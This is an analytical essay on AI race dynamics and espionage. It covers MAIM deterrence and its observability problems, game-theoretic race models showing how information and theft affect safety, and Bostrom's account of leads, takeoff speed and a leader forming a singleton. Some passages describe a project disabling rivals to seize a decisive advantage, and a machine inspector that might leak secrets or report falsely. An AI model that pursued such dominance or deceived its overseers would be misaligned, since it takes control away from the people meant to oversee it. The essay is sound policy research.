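Under the proposal, spies have to find dangerous projects early enough for sabotage to work, rather than reassure anyone that a rival is far behind. Governments also have to believe that their own projects will be found. As the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, MAIM is vulnerable here. The United States and China would have to observe each other's most advanced AI development effectively, and Arnold thinks both are prone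 to fail.

A state that misses the signs of a breakthrough will not act in time. One that sees signs which are not there may attack a harmless project. Rare events make false alarms especially hard to avoid, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that in any given year there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is really making a bid for dominance. Spies recognise a real bid 90 per cent of the time, and in 5 per cent of the years without one they raise a false alarm. The probability that an alarm is genuine is then

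(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

so almost three-quarters of the alarms would be false. A government could wait for better evidence before acting, but the waiting adds to the time it takes to respond, and a fast-moving project might not leave that much time.

It is also unclear what the spies should look for. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House and RAND, discusses whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before anyone has artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work. During that period, a large training run might be a bid for dominance or work on next year's commercial product. Under MAIM, a rival would have to decide which it was, perhaps without inside access to the project.

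MAIM is also hard to reconcile with security against theft. Intruders with enough access to degrade a laboratory's training run may well be able to copy its code or weights, so a laboratory that lets them in may lose its technology. If it shuts them out, it protects its lead, but the rival whose threat was supposed to keep the peace can no longer see what it is doing and is left with cruder options such as bombing the data centre.

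### Checking compliance without giving away secrets

Shulman suggested early on that machine intelligences could serve as inspectors, which would separate inspection from theft. A human inspector goes home knowing any secrets they have seen, whereas a machine could have unlimited access to a laboratory and still be unable to report anything except a treaty violation. Both sides would have to trust that the machine was neither leaking secrets nor reporting falsely, and ensuring this is itself a hard problem in AI security.

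Tim Fist, who works on technology policy, described a precedent for this in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the social effects of technology. Seismic monitoring made agreements such as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty possible. A network of seismometers can detect an underground explosion from far away without revealing how the bomb works. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a sign of large-scale training visible outside the laboratory, such as a large concentration of chips or an unusual demand for electricity.

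Frontier training today needs far more specialised hardware than Shulman and Armstrong assumed in 2011, which makes such signs easier to find. A few engineers can't train a leading model without access to many chips. A state might still hide a large data centre in a military bunker, a worry that came up in Fist's interview, or run a forbidden project inside a publicly known data centre.

Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposed an international body to monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large-scale training. Scher acknowledged that the body would have trouble telling benign AI work from dangerous work. A limit on the size of training runs avoids part of this problem, because inspectors can measure how much computing power a project uses without judging what the result is for. But Scher would also restrict research, and inspectors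 can't detect new ideas by measuring computing power. If better algorithms let a project do more with the same chips, a fixed limit on computing power protects the other parties less each year.

The War on the Rocks analysis breaks the problem into four questions: what the parties must observe, who must reveal it, what else they would reveal in doing so, and whether they would detect a breach soon enough for it to matter. A machine inspector would help mainly with the third. Counting chips also reveals little else, but it is a poor way to observe what matters, because two data centres of the same size may be doing very different work. Parties to an agreement would decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what would follow, which could cut the time they need to respond. Under MAIM, each state makes that judgement alone, about a rival that may not have accepted any limit.

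According to the same analysis, better verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. Dodge and Hochberg argued against AI arms control in July 2026, and attributed the growing investment by the United States, China and others to AI's potential to make a state more powerful. A month earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the United States and China, and wrote that only money and physical limits were constraining the race.

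## 2013: A race model in which knowing more makes everyone less safe

The arguments about spying between states depend on whether a project becomes more or less careful when it knows more about its rivals. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues tried to answer this with a mathematical model of the race to build the first powerful AI. The model reduces the race to a single round in which each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. They were surprised to find that bitter rivals take the greatest risks when they know the most about one another.

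### The rules of the race

There are n teams. Chance gives each team a capability c somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. With probability s that AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The losers' safety levels make no difference to this chance.

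A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

μ sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 10, teams' capabilities usually differ by more than one point, so recklessness seldom changes who wins. If μ is 0.5, a team with no capability can beat the most capable team possible by being reckless while the other is careful. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the technology largely determines μ, though funders could favour lines of research in which taking risks gains a team little.

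The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that real teams might reach it step by step, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

### What the teams choose

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium for three states of knowledge. In all of them, safety is capped at 1.

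With no information, a team does not know even its own capability. This sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the situation in AI research at the time. Organisations knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. All teams choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

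es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

With private information, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team of capability x chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1)

Capable teams are more careful, because they will probably win without taking risks. Weak teams gamble.

With public information, everyone knows everyone's capability, and only the top two teams matter. Let Δ be the gap between them and s the top team's safety. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, which is worth doing only if

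s − Δ > (1 − e)s, that is, if s > Δ/e

The top team therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest level at which the second team has no reason to undercut it.

Take two teams with enmity 1 and μ = 2. With no information, both choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is 0. With private information, a team of capability x chooses x/2. The better of two numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 2 is 4/3 on average, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. With public information, the winner's safety equals the gap, up to a maximum of 1. Smaller gaps are more likely than larger ones, and averaging over them gives a risk of

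∫ (1 − Δ) × (2 − Δ)/2 dΔ, from Δ = 0 to Δ = 1, = 5/12

The table gives the risk for this race and for some others, all calculated from the 2013 formulas.

| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0 | 1/3 (33%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| 2 teams, enmity ½, μ = 1 | 0 | 5/9 (56%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
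| 2 teams, enmity 1, μ = 10 | 0 | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, μ = 10 | 0 | 0.5% | 22% |

### Why knowledge does harm, and when it doesn't

When teams know only their own capabilities, a race is dangerous only if the winner is weak, which means that all the teams are weak. If they also know each other's capabilities, the race is dangerous whenever the two best teams are close, however strong they are. Suppose that in the race with μ = 2 the teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.95 and the risk is 5 per cent. If each knows both, the winner's safety level drops to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 per cent.

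Public information can also make the leader safer. If the capabilities are 1.9 and 0.4, a leader with public information knows it can be completely safe and still win, while a leader with private information still takes its 5 per cent risk. But when enmity is high, close races are common and dangerous enough that public information raises the overall risk. The difference widens as ability becomes more important. For large μ, the risk with private information falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ, because all n teams would have to be weak at once, while the risk with public information falls only in proportion to 1/μ.

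Armstrong and colleagues found an exception where μ and enmity are both low. In the table's race with enmity ½ and μ = 1, public information is safer than private. The leader can be completely safe there with a gap of more than ½, because a rival that minds losing less is less eager to undercut it. With private information, even the ablest possible team chooses a safety level of only 2/3. If enmity stays at ½ and μ rises above 5/3, public information is again more dangerous than private. Having no information is never more dangerous than having either kind.

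When information is public, adding teams always increases the danger. When teams have no information, adding more also increases it, unless everyone is still completely safe. With private information and a high μ, adding teams reduces the danger, because the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless recommended encouraging teams to merge. Splitting them up would help only in special cases, and the separated teams would somehow have to forget one another's capabilities. More recently, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) showed that fragmentation shifts an industry's fixed pool of resources towards speed, which also points towards having fewer competitors.

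Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might share more about their capabilities when μ and enmity are both low, and keep the information to themselves when either is high. They added that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams would need for any agreement to slow down.

### Adding theft to the model

The 2013 model assigns each team's capability at random, independently of the other teams', and no team can raise its capability by copying a rival. By itself, the model's result therefore implies nothing about technology theft.

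The following extension is not in the 2013 report. Take the race with two teams, enmity 1 and μ = 2, in which both capabilities are public. Before the teams choose their safety levels, the second team steals enough technology to halve the gap, and the leader knows it. The leader's safety falls from Δ to Δ/2, and the risk becomes

∫ (1 − Δ/2) × (2 − Δ)/2 dΔ, from Δ = 0 to Δ = 2, = 2/3

Spying can thus raise the risk in two ways. In this example, making private information public raises it from 1/3 to 5/12, and also halving the gap raises it to 2/3, an increase three times as large as the first.

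The thief doesn't win more often, because the leader cuts its own precautions just enough to stay in front. If the leader doesn't know about the theft, the outcome is worse still. Suppose the leader believes the gap is 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, but the gap is really 0.4. The thief can then win with a safety level just under 0.4. Averaged over all possible gaps, a secret theft of this kind lets the thief win almost every race, and the risk of disaster is 3/4.

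Voluntary sharing would narrow the gap too, but it might also reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues listed sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to build trust between teams. Since safety in the public case is Δ/e, sharing makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap. Theft is likely to raise enmity once the victim finds out. If the gap halves and enmity doubles from ½ to 1, a leader that was already taking less than full precautions keeps only a quarter of its former safety.

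These figures depend on the arbitrary assumption that theft halves the gap, and on the 2013 model's other simplifications. One of those simplifications may exaggerate the harm. In the model, a team can make its AI safer only by working more slowly, so a thief cannot steal a method that improves safety without slowing it down. A real thief might also copy some of the leader's safety techniques.

### A cliff at the finishing line

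A forum post from 2018, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, traces the race to the bottom to the rule that the team with the higher score wins for certain. When two equally matched teams put almost equal effort into speed, the team slightly behind can turn a certain loss into a certain win by giving up a tiny amount of safety, so it always gains by doing so. Its rival is then slightly behind and does the same.

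The post replaces the cliff with a slope, on which extra effort raises a team's chance of winning gradually. A team should then move resources from safety to speed only if

(relative fall in its chance of a safe AI) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins)

For example, suppose two equally careful teams each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and each values the other's success at 60 per cent of its own. The relative loss if the rival wins is then 0.4. Going from a 50 to a 51 per cent chance of winning is a relative rise of 2 per cent, so a team should do it only if its chance of building a safe AI falls by less than 0.8 per cent of its present value (0.4 × 2 per cent). If the rival is much more careful, its victory may be the better outcome, and the team should move resources towards safety.

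The post also covers the case where a reckless rival is more likely to win. A reader found a mistake in the calculation, and the post's author accepted the correction. On the post's assumptions, the more careful team should speed up only if its chance of winning is below a quarter, however reckless the rival is.

Uncertainty about other teams' capabilities also smooths the cliff. A team that doesn't know its rival's capabilities can't tell how much safety it would have to cut to take the lead, so each cut only improves its odds of winning. Public information restores the cliff. In the discussion under the post, one reader argued that real races mostly have no cliff, since nobody is sure who will win and a company that comes second can still make plenty of money. On this view, a little more information about rivals probably does no harm.

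The argument is persuasive for commercial products but weaker for the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had in mind. In that race, the first powerful AI might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, so second place could be worth very little, although luck would still affect who came first.

### When luck helps decide the winner

Emery-Xu and colleagues built luck into the 2013 model. Two states race, and each again has a score k equal to its capability minus its safety. State i beats state j with probability

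exp(m kᵢ) / (exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a score 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and over 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the 2013 one. As an illustration of luck in real research, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager mention that Soviet scientists had discovered that graphite could serve as a neutron moderator in a reactor, but failed to apply this in their nuclear programme. Enrico Fermi was the first to use it.

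When m is close to 0, neither state takes any risk, because cutting corners would hardly improve its chances. Risk usually rises with m. In the main numerical example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, private information is more dangerous than public information when m is below about 6, and less dangerous above that. States that know they are close have less reason to take risks when a small advantage only slightly improves their odds, and states that know they are far apart can also take fewer risks. States that know only their own capability never learn that the race is effectively over. A state with no information, even about itself, is at least as safe as one with private information at every level of m.

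The threshold of 6 is specific to this example. At these values of μ and enmity, the 2013 formulas give almost exactly the same risk for private and public information, about 49 per cent, so the example starts near the point where the riskier kind of information changes. Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a general condition on μ under which public information is riskier when victory is certain. Their printed condition contains (enmity + 1) cubed, but the 2013 formulas give (enmity + 1) squared.

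For AI, it is hard to judge how decisive the race is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the same work, suggested that the race would be highly decisive if developers could reach powerful AI simply by training known algorithms with more computing power, and less decisive if they still had to find unknown methods. A leaked recipe tells every team what works, so it may make the race more decisive and thereby also make knowledge of rivals' positions more dangerous. The model does not include this further effect of leaks.

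The atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. It sharply increased its spending and later went ahead with the first test, even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

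Emery-Xu and colleagues also looked for cases where ignorance or knowledge had affected a race. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that race. But Sputnik's launch showed everyone what the Soviet Union could do, and this led President Eisenhower to prioritise a satellite programme he had been content to leave behind schedule. The cases illustrate the model's two effects but don't show how often each occurs.

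Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety affect the risk of disaster. Both states then invest less in safety, because each bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit, and the overall risk rises. This version may describe a follower that has stolen a powerful system better than the original does, since such a follower could cause a disaster without ever having led the race.

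Emery-Xu and colleagues mention effective espionage as one way capabilities could become public. Neither state in their model can choose to spy. They leave that for future research, although they note that spying probably advanced the Soviet bomb by a year or two. Their model, too, leaves out any technology gained by spying.

### Giving technology away in return for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modeled a race in which technology does move between rivals, but through deliberate sharing. They asked whether a leading state could give some of its discoveries to a laggard that agreed to stay out of the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

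Two states begin with different amounts of AI knowledge. In each period, each state can fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both. Any discovery could be the transformative one that ends the race. Under the agreement, the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same size. If either side cheats, the agreement ends and the race begins.

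The laggard can rely on the agreement because it stays close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing. Paying the laggard in cash doesn't always work as well, because the gap would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader might then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money and race.

Whether both sides want the agreement depends on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, because it has a good chance of winning. At a gap of two discoveries, both sides prefer the agreement. At three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries and race. Higher stakes can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager reduced the cost of losing from 4 to 1 in this example, the leader no longer had enough reason to share its discoveries at any gap. In other cases, where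 ordinary advances in AI bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any agreement.

The effect of theft on this bargain would depend on the initial gap. Other things being equal, a theft that cut the gap from three discoveries to two could make an agreement possible, while one that cut it from two to one could destroy an existing agreement. A laggard that can steal the leader's older discoveries also has less reason to bargain for them.

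Information works differently here than in the 2013 model, because a state can punish a breach it notices. But for some parameter values, the agreement survives even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, or if the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. Stafford and Trager argued that the harm in the 2013 model comes from knowing exactly what it takes to outdo a rival when doing slightly more guarantees victory, rather than directly from knowing who is ahead.

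Their historical example, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, also shows the danger of sharing. Access to civilian nuclear technology helped persuade many countries to sign, but Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries given that access became more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them.

Models differ on whether a narrower gap makes a race more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy technology before they know how to make it safe, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Theft that let it catch up would remove that restraint. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk between bitter enemies and lowers it between milder rivals. In that model, theft could make a race between bitter enemies safer by narrowing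 the gap, the opposite of its effect in the extension above.

### Race models from 2024 to 2026

In several recent models, rivals can watch and respond to each other over time, and information is more often helpful. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. Every advance adds to the chance of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the proportional gain in profit from a little more progress no longer exceeds the added risk. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

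Even in this model, faster detection does not always help. Suppose each firm has only moderate trust that the other will behave rationally. If detection is slow, both may be willing to stop immediately. If it is somewhat faster, each firm is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so the immediate stop can break down. If detection is faster still, stopping works again.

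In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and resume. The model assumes that safety research advances at a steady rate and that the danger depends on how far the leading firm's AI has moved ahead of that research. It also allows for a gap between what a firm has built and what it has released. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for the two to keep to a safe pace. In the 2013 model, each team moves only once, so it cannot reward a rival for holding back. If teams can reward each other, a spy who uncovers hidden progress might help them hold back, much as some of the arguments for mutual observation suggest.

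*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some behavioural evidence. Participants' position in the race affected how much risk they took, and unsafe choices could spread as they responded to one another. Their general appetite for risk did not significantly predict their later choices once the experimenters controlled for position and earlier play. The effect of position resembles the 2013 model with public information and maximum enmity, in which the second team drops all its precautions. An idealised game is weak evidence about governments or large companies, but this one suggests that telling a team it is behind can be dangerous even if its members are not especially inclined to take risks.

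*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to limit AI development, includes leakage explicitly. The follower starts six months behind the leader and advances through its own work and through knowledge that reaches it from the leader. The follower's safety knowledge grows at only half the leader's rate, and once the follower passes a set level of capability, it becomes a separate source of catastrophic risk. If knowledge spread faster, a less careful project would therefore become dangerous sooner. The model uses a single term for this flow of knowledge and does not distinguish theft from publication or staff moves.

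None of these models includes theft as an option for teams. Yet in the role-playing games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), where people played AI developers and governments, the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that operations less ambitious than stealing the weights could still erase a substantial part of a project's lead. A model that included theft would have to specify how much of the gap each kind of operation closes, what it costs, and how likely the victim is to notice.

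## 2014: Superintelligence on spying, imitation and the size of the lead

The race models take the gap between rivals as given, but Bostrom tried to estimate its size in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to dictate the future. The answer depends mainly on how long the takeoff lasts and how much time separates rival projects, a gap that spying and imitation can shorten.

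### Six races between the superpowers

To see how large such gaps usually are, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted for military reasons or prestige. The table gives the year each superpower got the technology, the next country to get it, and Bostrom's approximate figure for the lag between the superpowers.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Next country | Lag between the superpowers |
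|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | United Kingdom, 1952 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | United Kingdom, 1957 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | France, 1965 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | China, 2003 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1959 | 1960 | United Kingdom, 1968 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | United Kingdom, 1979 | 60 months |

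Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. The six lags average about 26 months, but they vary a lot, and some depend on what counts as catching up. For the fusion bomb, Bostrom gives a lag of 36 months, counting to a 1955 test of what he calls the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb. The Soviet Union had already tested a bomb with some fusion reactions in 1953, and counting to that test would cut the lag to less than a year.

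Countries outside the top two usually took much longer. Britain got its long-range missiles by buying Polaris from the United States, so a leader's willingness to sell to its allies can matter as much as its security.

All six technologies needed factories and test sites. Bostrom thought mathematical discoveries might be a closer comparison for AI, because they need no new physical infrastructure. His example was public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. British government cryptographers knew two of its central ideas by the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academics discovered the same ideas independently in 1976 and 1978, so the British lost their lead within a few years without any theft.

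Secrets used to last much longer. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, and the penalty for revealing the technique or exporting silkworms was death. According to a story that Bostrom suspected was too good to be true, a Japanese expedition around AD 300 captured some silkworm eggs and four girls, whom it forced to explain the craft. Bostrom expected globalisation and surveillance to shorten lags further but not eliminate them, because some projects will always have better staff, better leadership or more luck.

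Bostrom also noted that adding competitors narrows the gap between first and second place only slowly. Suppose projects work independently and their finishing dates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 12 months. The expected gap is then about 13.5 months with two projects, 6.4 months with ten and 4.3 months with a hundred. But a follower that steals from the leader is not working independently, so theft could make the gap much smaller.

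### Lead length against takeoff length

Bostrom wrote the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. The effort comes from the project's staff, the rest of the world and the AI itself. At first the AI contributes little. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, it contributes more than everyone else combined, and each improvement also increases the effort going into the next one.

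In one of Bostrom's illustrations, an AI's ability doubles every 18 months while people do the work of improving it. Once the AI reaches the crossover, where it does most of that work itself, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months the AI is a thousand times as capable. Bostrom chose the assumptions to show how strong the feedback could be, and said that many other paths were possible.

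Two projects can be in takeoff at the same time only if the lead is shorter than the takeoff. If the lead is 26 months and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes about two years before the follower starts. If the takeoff lasts 20 years, the two overlap for almost 18 years. Bostrom therefore thought it highly unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff together, and highly likely that several would go through a slow one together. In a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, projects might or might not overlap. If it lasted a year, for example, they would overlap for only the three shortest of the six lags in the table.

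Even if two projects' takeoffs overlap, the first may finish far ahead. Bostrom imagined a takeoff that lasts a year, with a second project starting six months after the first. Each project needs nine months to reach the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence (intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined). The leader gets there in month 12, when the follower is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thought the leader could use those three months to disable its rival and form a singleton. He compared the projects to two cyclists climbing a hill, with the gap between them widening once the first reaches the top and speeds down the other side.

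### What narrows a lead and what widens it

In Bostrom's account, imitation is the main force that narrows a lead. Followers can copy the leader's innovations, especially where intellectual property law is weak. In many of the six races, the follower benefited from espionage and public information. Just knowing that an invention works can encourage others to develop it, and fear of falling behind makes them try harder. Competitors may hire the leader's unhappy employees or bribe them to become informants. The leader's own government may also tax it heavily, seize it, or break it up as a monopoly.

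Other forces help a leader that is already well ahead. Bostrom argued that a follower too far behind may not understand what the leader is doing, or may lack the technology to use it. A leader with a large enough advantage might also be able to sabotage its rivals' work and keep its own secrets from leaking. If so, theft is most useful while the gap is small.

Bostrom expected a project run by an AI to find secrets easier to keep, because the parts of an AI system need not have interests of their own and there would be no disgruntled employees to poach or bribe. Human organisations become less efficient as they grow, partly because they struggle to keep trade secrets. But Bostrom added in a note that a seed AI (an early AI able to improve itself) could be especially easy to steal, because a thief could send it over a network or carry it out on a memory device. A project would face this risk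 as soon as it had a seed AI, while the risk from employees would remain until the AI had replaced them.

Bostrom also thought that if two projects follow different approaches and one works better, the other might need many months to switch, even if it can watch its rival closely. A reader called Larks, commenting on Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, asked why, since a follower with access to the leader's code could run it. Larks added that a government capable of such close monitoring could probably afford a team to reverse-engineer anything the leader had disguised.

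Another reader replied that the follower might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might be written for different computers. A third pointed out that Bostrom had mentioned only close monitoring, not access to code. This distinction seems to settle the matter, because a follower that knows only what its rival is doing may well need months to catch up, while one that has stolen the working system may not.

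### When theft would change the outcome

Bostrom's example of a year-long takeoff does not include theft. Suppose that a spy copies the leader's system in month 9, just as it reaches the crossover, and that the follower needs a month to get the copy running. The follower then reaches strong superintelligence in month 13, one month after the leader instead of six. A theft in month 12 would probably come too late, because the leader would already have strong superintelligence and might be able to disable its rival before the copy was running.

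If the whole takeoff lasts two days, a follower that needs a month to use what it steals gains nothing from stealing during the takeoff. But a follower that stole the seed AI in the weeks before, and already had it working, could start its own takeoff on the same day as the leader, or earlier if it was less careful. Security just before a fast takeoff therefore matters more than it would before a slower one.

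In a slow takeoff, no single theft is likely to decide the outcome, but regular theft could keep several projects close together for years.

Bostrom's clearest statement about theft concerns the period after the first takeoff. He imagined two projects completing that takeoff a few days apart, with research then running thousands or millions of times faster than human research. If another major breakthrough remained, such as a better kind of AI, a lead of a few days might then be decisive. But he added that this effect would disappear if diffusion, "via espionage or other channels", sped up as much as research did.

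The formula 2^(D/T) from the comparison of Hanson and Yudkowsky gives the same result. If the leader's ability doubles a thousand times faster, but the follower also copies it a thousand times faster, D/T and the leader's advantage stay the same. New software might spread at that speed, but anything that requires new factories probably would not.

### Would governments notice?

Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to takeoff. He thought a powerful state might also try to acquire a foreign project by espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats or conquest. If that failed, the state might destroy the project.

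Whether a government could do any of this in time depends on the speed of the takeoff. News of a slow takeoff would have years to spread. During a fast one, outsiders could do little they had not prepared in advance. Bostrom thought secrecy could matter most in a moderate takeoff, when a small group of insiders might hide it for months. The group could be a covert military programme, a company or even a few hackers in a basement. But if intelligence agencies already saw AI as a national security matter, they would probably be watching the most promising private projects.

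In 2014 intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for AI projects, although Bostrom noted that they might have been doing so in secret. He expected them to start once prestigious scientists believed that superintelligence might be near. An agency that only wanted to follow the leading project could concentrate on the few with the most resources. Preventing all unauthorised work would be much harder, because Bostrom assumed that AI research needed only a personal computer. Developing the leading models now takes far more computing power than that.

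Agencies could still identify most of the capable researchers from their papers, conference talks, forum posts and contacts. But a project that wanted to stay hidden could pretend to be developing ordinary software, and only highly skilled people reading its code would find out. It could also spread its staff over many places and connect them through encrypted channels. Bostrom noted that dispersing staff would protect the project from a military attack but make it harder to keep them from defecting, leaking or being kidnapped.

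Governments might also fail to understand what they saw. Some breakthroughs give little warning, and officials might avoid a subject associated with hype or discredited people. Bostrom recalled how much effort it took to interest the American government in the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, who remained sceptical even after the project reached full scale. Bostrom concluded that a total intelligence failure was possible.

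Larks also concluded that a government worried about small AI projects may find it easier to build AI first than to ban it. It can seize a successful project fairly easily, because such projects have money, well-known staff and a presence at conferences, but small projects may escape its attention. A government that tried to build AI first would add another competitor to the race.

### What a lead is worth for safety

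Chapter 14 is about strategy before and during an intelligence explosion, including what a project could do with a lead. The main use of a lead is to work on what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to control what a superintelligence does.

Bostrom's most striking example involves whole brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead in developing emulations, and its first ones are cooperative, patient and concerned about safety. If they run 100,000 times as fast as a human brain, they can spend 50,000 subjective years working on making AI safe before any rival has its own emulations. Bostrom added that if the leader uses the six months to form a singleton, it can give the emulations as much time as they need.

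By the same arithmetic, a thief who shortened the lead by one day would deprive the emulations of about 270 years of research. That loss may not matter, because if they could solve the problem in 1,000 of their years, they would need a lead of less than four days. The faster a project can do its safety work, the more of its lead it can lose and still finish that work. Human researchers cannot speed up in this way, so a project that relies on them needs a lead of months or years.

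For such a project, a lead mainly reduces the pressure to cut corners. In his summary of the 2013 race model, Bostrom wrote that more information is always bad on average, although the 2013 report had found an exception when rivals are not bitter enemies and ability matters little. He also wrote that a project can act as if it were in a race even when it has no competitors. The Allies would probably have taken longer to build the atomic bomb if they had not wrongly believed that Germany was close. A lead therefore does little for safety if the leader doesn't know about it.

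If the winner will take everything, a state that can see it is falling behind might attack instead of waiting to lose. The leader might expect this and attack first. Bostrom thought competing companies or academic teams would do much less direct damage to each other, but the loss of precautions could still make the overall result almost as bad.

Bostrom's other complaint about races was that hostile projects would be less likely to share ideas about the control problem. In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, Tomasik answered that such projects would not share ideas about capabilities either. Less sharing would then make everyone slower as well as less safe, and the overall effect is unclear. Tomasik wrote that Bostrom had not mentioned this, but Bostrom did make the point in a note, where he wrote that more sharing might slightly raise the collective intelligence of the research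 community.

Tomasik's argument is sound if rivals learn from each other only when they choose to, but spying weakens it. A government that steals from its rival will probably look first for whatever makes the rival's AI powerful, because it wants to catch up. It may give less priority to methods of making AI safe, particularly if they slow the work down. Hostile projects could then learn much more from each other about capabilities than about safety.

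### Could one project outgrow everyone else?

Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast increase in capability would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such an increase, he saw little reason to think AI would differ from other technologies. A small group with a new technology usually sells or leases it, because it is worth more when more people use it. In a war the group may fear strengthening its enemies, but Christiano expected it to share with allies until at most a handful of factions were left.

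His estimate that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity was, if anything, too low. Such a rise would give the project the equivalent of a $10 trillion budget, about an eighth of the world's annual output in 2014. Christiano noted that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

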